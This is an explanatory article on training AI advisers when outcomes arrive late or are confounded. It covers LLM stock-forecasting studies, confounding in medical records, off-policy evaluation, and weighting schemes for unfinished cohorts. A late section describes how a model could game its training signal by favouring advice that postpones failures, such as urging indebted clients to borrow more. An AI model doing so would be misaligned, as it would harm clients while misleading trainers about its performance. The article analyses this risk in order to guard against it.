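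In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to forecast returns on large American stocks 1 to 126 trading days ahead. The models looked up prices and news from before each decision date. They learned first from filtered examples and then from rewards based on actual returns. All the training returns were known by the end of 2023, and testing began in May 2025. The larger model's score rose from 27.4 to 54.7 out of 100, above the best frontier model's 52.4.

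However, the researchers used the known outcome to choose the test cases. They kept a case only if the earlier evidence supported the price movement that followed, which no adviser can know in advance. In the latest test period, 130 of 412 candidates passed this filter. On all 412, the larger model scored 35.2, a simple momentum rule scored 28.3, and the smaller trained model scored 25.9.

The scoring rule also favours bold forecasts. A forecast in the wrong direction scores zero, and one in the right direction scores more the closer it is in size to the actual return. Suppose a stock is equally likely to rise or fall by 5%. The best estimate of its average return is zero, which scores nothing, while a forecast of +5% scores 100 half the time. About 79% of the larger model's improvement came from forecasts that were closer in size to the actual returns. The models may still have learned something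 about particular stocks. When Guo and colleagues shuffled the smaller model's forecasts among cases with the same horizon, its score fell from 47.0 to 28.3. They did not measure what an investor would have earned after trading costs.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured the returns of six general-purpose models that traded 56 large American stocks in three replayed periods: a rally, a slow decline and a crash. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure to the market and to broad styles of stock accounted for 78% of the return. Compared with random picks from the same sector on the same day, the models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill.

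Luck made a large difference in these tests. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. The 95% interval for a run's Sharpe ratio, which is like the information ratio but measured against cash, was typically 3.9 units wide. This matches the formula for one year of data, which gives a standard error of 1/√1, or 1, and so an interval that extends 1.96 in each direction.

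Some shorter tests look more encouraging. In *StockBench* (2025), most models beat a buy-and-hold strategy over four months, and several earned more than 2% while it earned 0.4%. But the same formula gives a standard error of 1.7 for a yearly ratio estimated from four months, so this is very weak evidence of skill. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) tested two earlier trading agents over much longer periods, and both did worse than simple market baselines. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) followed 3,505 user-funded agents for 21 days and several hundred others over a summer. Neither group showed any ability to predict which way prices would move. The agents shared the same few weeks of market history, which limits how much their large number adds to the evidence.

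Other qualities of financial advice are much easier to learn from results. In Wang's tests, an instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets lowered one model's share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points and its largest loss from a peak by 9.4 points, though the comparison covered only six pairs of runs. A trainer can also check within minutes whether a plan charges high fees, puts all of a client's savings into one company or ignores a debt. These checks may prevent more harm than a reward based on noisy returns, although they don't show whether the investments will do well.

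### Sicker patients and unfollowed treatment

In medicine, the main difficulty is that doctors choose treatments for a reason. Suppose a strong drug reduces deaths among both mild and severe cases, but doctors give it mostly to the severe ones:

| | Strong drug | Standard drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 8 of 100 die (8%) | 40 of 400 die (10%) |
| Severe cases | 120 of 400 die (30%) | 40 of 100 die (40%) |
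| All cases | 128 of 500 die (25.6%) | 80 of 500 die (16%) |

The better drug appears much worse because of confounding by severity, so a model trained on the overall death rates will learn to avoid it. Waiting longer doesn't help, because these outcomes are already final. The trainer would need to know what would have happened to each patient on the other drug, which no record contains.

Patients also don't always follow the advice. Those who do tend to differ from those who don't, so judging a treatment only by the patients who took it can be misleading. The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial of heart drugs, showed this in 1980 with its placebo group. Among men who took at least 80% of their placebo pills, 15.1% died within five years, compared with 28.2% of those who took fewer. Adjusting for 40 recorded characteristics only narrowed the gap to 16.4% and 25.8%. The pills had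 no active ingredient, so most of the difference must have come from something about the men that the trial hadn't recorded.

Random assignment solves both problems if researchers compare everyone assigned to one treatment with everyone assigned to the other, whether or not they followed it. But including people who didn't follow it makes the measured effect smaller. Suppose good advice reduces failures from 15% to 10%, but only 60% of clients follow it. The group that receives it will have a 12% failure rate, so the difference shrinks from 5 points to 3. The trainer then needs about 1,040 cases in each group instead of 350.

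### Estimating how different advice would have fared

Without a trial, a trainer can try off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one adviser's decisions to estimate how another adviser would have done. The simplest version gives each case a weight:

weight = chance that the new adviser gives this advice / chance that the old adviser gave it

The estimate is the average of the outcomes after each is multiplied by its weight. In the drug example, suppose the new adviser would give everyone the strong drug. Doctors gave it to 20% of mild cases and 80% of severe ones, so mild cases get a weight of 5 and severe cases a weight of 1.25. The 8 deaths among mild cases count as 40, and the 120 among severe cases count as 150. The estimated death rate is 190 in 1,000, or 19%. The same calculation for the standard drug gives 25%. Both figures are correct, and the strong drug now looks better.

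This works only because the records show how ill each patient was. Without that information, every patient would get a weight of 2, and the estimates would still be 25.6% and 16%. The method also can't evaluate advice that the old adviser never gave, since the weight would require dividing by zero. Almost every answer a language model gives is worded differently from those in the records, so the trainer must first group answers by a broader feature, such as the drug they recommend. This grouping ignores differences in tone or explanation that may affect whether patients follow the advice.

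The number of patients whose treatment matches a system's recommendations falls quickly as the number of decisions grows. Suppose a system makes a recommendation every four hours for three days, which is 18 decisions, and doctors would agree with each one 70% of the time. Only 0.7¹⁸, or 0.16%, of patients will have received the recommended treatment throughout. In a database of 10,000 patients, that is about 16 people.

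The best-known dispute over these limits concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski and colleagues (2018) trained a system on hospital records to choose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The system chose doses every four hours and was rewarded according to whether the patient survived. Its choices scored higher than the doctors' in off-policy evaluation. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched those the system recommended.

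Gottesman and colleagues (2019) responded in *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* by asking whether such systems have access to everything that influenced the doctors, and how many patients an estimate depends on. The first question also applies to the lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the system's recommendations. A doctor may give far more than the recommended dose because a patient is visibly getting worse in a way the records don't capture, and such a patient is more likely to die under any treatment. The sepsis results are a good reason to run a trial, but they don't show that the system would save lives.

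### Strategic advice

Strategic advice has few comparable cases. If good advice on mergers succeeds 60% of the time and bad advice 40% of the time, a trainer needs about 48 finished mergers for each kind of advice to tell the two apart. A large company might take decades to make that many, and the early ones would have happened in a different economy. Pooling data from several companies provides more cases, but the cases are less alike.

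In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Late outcomes can therefore distinguish good forecasters from others on some subjects, though by then much of their advice may be out of date.

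Advice can also change the event it concerns. Suppose a model warns a company that a competitor has a 70% chance of entering its market, so the company cuts its prices and the competitor stays away. A trainer who scores the warning by the outcome will penalise it, although it may have been correct and useful. The model could instead give one forecast for each option, such as 70% if prices stay the same and 20% if they fall. The trainer can then score the forecast for the option the company chose, but can never score the other one.

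### Predicting which research will matter

Choosing a research project is also a strategic decision, and many more cases are available to learn from. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from titles and abstracts which of two papers had more citations, using 720,341 pairs matched by field and publication date. Their main model's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On papers from 2025, after the training period, it rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. The improvement also held when both papers in a pair were linked to the same academic, so the model had not simply learned to favour famous researchers or universities.

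Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it will ever receive, but they counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the papers were about 7 to 19 months old. Matching papers by date corrects for this if they gain citations at the same pace, because both counts are then the same fraction of their final totals. It fails if the better paper gains citations more slowly. Suppose one paper has 40 citations after a year and eventually gets 50, while another has 20 and eventually gets 200. This pair would pass the filters for the training data, and its label would wrongly favour the first paper. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some influential papers receive few citations at first.

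They then used one of these judges to train a second model to propose research ideas. Three other language models rated its ideas above the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. This is evidence that the ideas look more promising, but nobody has carried them out. If nobody does, citation counts will never reveal the judge's mistakes about slow-developing work. And if many researchers choose projects with such a model, the topics it proposes most often may attract more citations simply because more people are working on them.

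## How much weight an unfinished outcome should get

An unfinished outcome needs two weights, which are easy to confuse. The correction weight, which is largest for young cases, makes up for failures that are still hidden. At month 1 of the running example, only a fifth of failures are visible, so each one has to count as five. The trust weight, which is smallest for young cases, sets how much the resulting estimate should count relative to one from a finished cohort. At month 1 it should be low, because the whole projection depends on about 20 failures.

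### Correction and trust

The correction weight is 1/F. The trust weight comes from comparing variances, assuming for now that the trainer knows F. Each of n recommendations has visibly failed with probability pF, so the number of visible failures has a variance of n × pF × (1 − pF). The trainer divides that number by nF to get the projected failure rate, which therefore has a variance of:

p(1 − pF) / (nF)

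For a finished cohort of the same size, F is 1 and the variance is p(1 − p)/n. Precision is the inverse of variance, so the precision of the young cohort relative to the finished one is:

trust weight = F(1 − p) / (1 − pF)

| Age in months | Share developed, F | Correction weight | Trust weight | Typical error of the projected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.18 | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.47 | 1.4 points |
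| 6 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 1.1 points |
| 12 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 points |

A one-month cohort of 1,000 recommendations therefore counts as about 184 finished cases. When failures are rare, the trust weight is close to F. If F is 0.2, the weight is 0.198 when 1% of cases eventually fail and 0.11 when half do.

Using the trust weight alone still gives a biased answer. In the Kaplan-Meier example, the cohorts are twelve, six, three and one months old. Weighting them in proportion to F gives the younger cohorts less influence, but it raises the uncorrected failure rate only from 6.25% to 7.7%, because the younger cohorts' visible rates are still too low.

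The correction weight alone gives young cohorts too much influence. For example, feedback-shift weights at month 1 count the 20 visible failures as 100 and the 980 silent cases as 900, so the cohort has the same total weight as a finished one. Multiplying all of the cohort's weights by 0.18 would fix this. Chapelle's likelihood doesn't need this step because a young silent case already affects the estimate less than a confirmed success.

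If the trainer applies both weights and uses F as the trust weight, the result is the Cape Cod estimate. Each cohort's projected rate is its visible failures divided by nF, and its weight is nF, so the average is all visible failures divided by the total of nF. Richman and Wüthrich (2026) show in *A Note on the Generalized Cape Cod Reserving Method* that these weights give the most precise unbiased average if the variance of a cohort's visible total is proportional to its exposure times F. This condition nearly holds when failures are rare. If chance adds ten failures to the youngest cohort, equal weights give 11.25%, while the Cape Cod weights and the exact trust weights both give 10.4%.

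### Partial follow-up in cancer trials

Doctors already use weights like these to look for the highest safe dose of a new cancer drug. In these trials, the next patient often needs a dose before the previous ones have finished follow-up. The time-to-event continual reassessment method, or TITE-CRM, lets doctors use the incomplete records. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* explains that the method multiplies p, the probability of serious harm at each dose, by a weight w between 0 and 1. A patient with no harm so far contributes 1 − wp to the likelihood, which is Chapelle's formula with w in place of F. A patient who has been harmed gets a weight of 1.

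Yin, Mander and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials*, found 61 trials that used the method. One of them, a pancreatic cancer trial, took 75 weeks, and they calculate that it would have taken 162 if each decision had required complete follow-up.

The weights in these trials were often little more than guesses. In 33 of the 61, researchers assumed that harm was equally likely at any time during follow-up. Yin and colleagues could rarely check this, because few patients were harmed and most trials did not report when the harm occurred. In other trials, researchers assumed that harm comes early. *Implementing the time-to-event continual reassessment method in the presence of partial orders* describes a head and neck cancer trial with a year of follow-up, in which a patient with no harm gets a weight of 60% after eight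 weeks and 80% after twelve. If harm were spread evenly over the year, the correct weight after eight weeks would be about 15%, and researchers would be counting patients as safe far too soon.

### When F is only an estimate

A trainer also has to estimate F. If the estimate comes from one closed cohort with 100 failures, F(1) has a standard error of 0.04, a fifth of its value. This adds an error of about 2 points to a projected rate of 10%, and the trust weight of the one-month cohort falls from 0.18 to 0.10. More recommendations would not reduce this part of the error, because the trainer would still divide by the same estimate of F.

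Richman and Wüthrich separate the two kinds of error in an example with ten accident years. For the chain ladder, random variation in future claims was 7.0% of the reserve and error in the development factors was 3.1%. They note that in many other datasets the second kind is not smaller than the first. Calcetero Vanegas and colleagues say that analysts who weight by inverse probabilities often leave the second kind out of their confidence intervals, although they could include it by repeating the whole calculation on resampled data.

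Clipping, or capping large correction weights, reduces noise but introduces bias. Suppose the trainer caps the weight at 3. The 20 failures visible at month 1 then count as 60, so the estimated failure rate is 6% instead of 10%. Whether this helps depends on the size of the cohort:

| Recommendations in the cohort | Typical error with a weight of 5 | Typical error with a cap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 4.2 points |
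| 100 | 7.0 points | 5.8 points |

For the small cohort, the cap reduces noise more than it adds bias. But it always pulls the estimate towards zero failures, so the kind of advice with the most failures still hidden looks better than it should. A low trust weight is usually a safer way to deal with noise, because it pulls the estimate towards the failure rate of older cohorts.

### The best time to wait

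If the true failure rate drifts, a finished cohort may no longer deserve the most trust, because it describes advice from a year ago. Gluck reports in *Balancing Development and Trend in Loss Reserve Analysis* that actuaries sometimes found the Cape Cod method gave too much weight to outdated results. In Richman and Wüthrich's example, projected claims per unit of premium fell over the ten years. The Cape Cod reserve was 7% higher than the chain ladder's, and they think it was probably too high.

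Gluck's simplest remedy is to multiply each cohort's weight by a decay factor for every year between it and the cohort the actuary wants to predict. He usually chose a factor between 50% and 100%, with 75% as the default. He also models drift as a random step in the true rate each period. The squared error from using an old cohort is then the sum of a noise term, which shrinks as the cohort develops, and a drift term, which grows with the cohort's age.

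In the running example, suppose the true failure rate moves up or down by about 0.5 points a month, or 1.7 points over a year. If a trainer estimates today's failure rate from a single cohort of age a, the expected squared error is:

p(1 − pF(a)) / (nF(a)) + a × (0.5 points)²

The table assumes that failures are spread evenly between the ages given earlier, so F is 0.35 at month 2 and 0.6 at month 4.

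| Age in months | Squared error from noise | Squared error from drift | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.25 | 2.27 points |
| 2 | 2.76 | 0.50 | 1.80 points |
| 3 | 1.90 | 0.75 | 1.63 points |
| 4 | 1.57 | 1.00 | 1.60 points |
| 6 | 1.15 | 1.50 | 1.63 points |
| 12 | 0.90 | 3.00 | 1.97 points |

The best wait is four months, although three to six months works almost as well. The best wait depends heavily on the amount of data. With 100 recommendations a month, noise matters more and the trainer should wait the full twelve months, while with 10,000 one month is best. This helps to explain why advertisers with millions of clicks can train after minutes, and why anyone training an adviser model with few clients should wait longer.

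The trainer can combine cohorts of different ages. In Gluck's model, each cohort's weight is inversely proportional to its total squared error, so the four-month cohort gets twice the weight of the one-month cohort and 1.5 times that of the twelve-month cohort. With a long record of monthly cohorts and the best possible weights, the typical error in this example falls to about 1.0 point.

These figures assume that the failure rate drifts gradually and the delay curve stays fixed. After a sudden change, such as a new tax rule, older cohorts may be worth much less than the formula implies. The delay curve can also go out of date, so Yasui and colleagues set their deadline at most seven days back rather than the full 30.

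### Advice that fails late

Weights based only on age can't correct for differences in how quickly kinds of advice fail. Suppose the model gives 1,000 recommendations each of advice A and advice B. Advice A fails 10% of the time, and half of its failures are visible by month 3. Advice B fails 15% of the time, but only a fifth of its failures are visible by then.

| At month 3 | Advice A | Advice B |
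|---|---|---|
| Visible failures | 50 | 30 |
| Failure rate from raw counts | 5% | 3% |
| With a common factor of 3.125 | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| With separate factors, capped at 3 | 10% | 9% |
| With separate factors of 2 and 5 | 10% | 15% |

As in the earlier comparison, the common factor (250 failures divided by the 80 visible) gives the right total but the wrong ranking. Capping the separate factors for each kind of advice also wrongly puts B ahead, because the cap lowers only the slower kind's factor. The ranking is correct only when each kind has its own uncapped factor.

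A model trained on the raw counts or the common factor will therefore learn to give advice B. If it switches completely from A to B, visible failures at month 3 will fall by 40%, while final failures will rise by 50%. More data will only make the trainer more confident in the wrong ranking. The correct factors give noisier estimates. With 1,000 recommendations of each kind, the estimated difference is 5 points with a standard error of 3.0, so the trainer would need about 1,500 of each for the difference to reach two standard errors.

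Normalising the scores doesn't help either. Suppose the trainer compares recommendations that similar clients received in the same month, scoring each visible failure −1 and everything else 0. As in group relative policy optimization, the trainer subtracts the group's average m and divides by its standard deviation s. If a common factor c multiplies every score r, it cancels:

(cr − cm) / (cs) = (r − m) / s

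On average, A scores −0.05 and B scores +0.05, whatever the factor, but on final outcomes A would score +0.08 and B −0.08. If the trainer only subtracts the average, the factor changes the size of the update but not its direction. A trust weight likewise only makes the model learn the wrong preference more slowly. A common factor is useful for comparing recommendations of different ages, because it stops newer ones from looking safer just by being new.

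Kuaishou's TWICE system provides some evidence that separate delay curves improve rankings in practice. Li and colleagues found that, on the company's own data, a single delay curve for all clicks closed only 39% of the gap in ranking accuracy left by the delay. The usual version, with ten characteristics, closed 73%, and doubling the number of characteristics raised this only to 74%. A trainer may therefore need to sort advice into only fairly broad kinds, as long as they capture the main differences in delay.

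### Why training makes old delay curves unreliable

Even separate curves can fail once the model starts to change its advice in response to them. The trainer's estimate of a failure rate is:

estimated rate = true rate × true F / assumed F

This estimate would fall by the same amount whether a model prevented a fifth of all failures or only delayed a fifth of the early ones until after month 3. Delaying them may be easier. For example, a model could advise clients who are short of money to take out another loan, which postpones a default without making it less likely. This can happen without the model intending it if training rewards answers that happen to have fewer visible failures.

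The assumed F describes advice from an older version of the model. Using a separate curve for each kind of advice corrects only for differences between the kinds the trainer has thought to distinguish. Within each kind, the model can still shift towards advice that fails more slowly.

This kind of delay is also difficult in theoretical work on bandits. *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays* (2020) gives an extreme case in which an option that always succeeds, but whose results never arrive, looks exactly like one that never succeeds. Similarly, a recommendation that always fails after the records end looks the same as one that never fails. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) studies options that a learner describes by a list of features. The performance lost to delay doesn't have to grow with the number of features if the delay depends only on the option, but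 it must grow if the delay depends on how bad the result is. The second case applies to the running example, because failures show up before successes can be confirmed, and the growth matters because advice written by a language model has a great many features.

Han's method counts missing results as successes. It doesn't assume a delay curve, but it still requires waiting. Within a single cohort, B would be certain to look worse than A only after its visible failure rate passed A's final rate of 10%, and by then two thirds of B's failures would be visible.

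A trainer can work out how much the unknown delay matters for a new kind of advice. If F(3) for advice B could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.5, then 30 visible failures are consistent with a final failure rate of 6% to 20%. That range includes A's 10%, so B's unfinished cases should get almost no weight in comparisons with A until more of them have matured. The trainer can also track the growth in visible failures, which normally increase by a factor of 1.6 between months 3 and 6. A much larger increase for a new version would suggest that its failures are arriving later. This check works only if enough of the delayed failures appear by month 6.

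### Evidence from deployed systems

There seems to be no documented case of a deployed system that learned to produce outputs that fail late. None appears in the published tests from Twitter, Taobao, Kuaishou and Spotify. This is only weakly reassuring about slower outcomes, because these companies see final results within about two months and can correct a mistake before the model has trained on it for long.

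Cancer drug trials are a partial parallel, though doctors rather than a model make the choice. Doctors traditionally chose doses based on the serious harm they saw in the first treatment cycle, usually 28 days. *Design considerations for early-phase clinical trials of immune-oncology agents* explains that this suited chemotherapy, which tends to cause such harm early, but not drugs that act on the immune system. Among 576 melanoma patients who took one of these drugs, nivolumab, the median time to a side effect ranged from 5 weeks for the skin to 15 weeks for the kidneys. Yin and colleagues report that in trials of another cancer drug, bortezomib, 54% of the harms serious enough to limit the dose came after the first cycle.

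A dose that causes harm late can look safe when doctors choose it. Murphy, Halford and Symeonides (2023), in *Project Optimus, an FDA initiative*, cite a review of large trials that gave targeted cancer drugs at the doses recommended by early trials. In those large trials, 48% of patients needed a dose change. Late harm is only one possible reason. The early trials aimed for the highest dose patients could tolerate, so many patients may have had trouble with it from the start.
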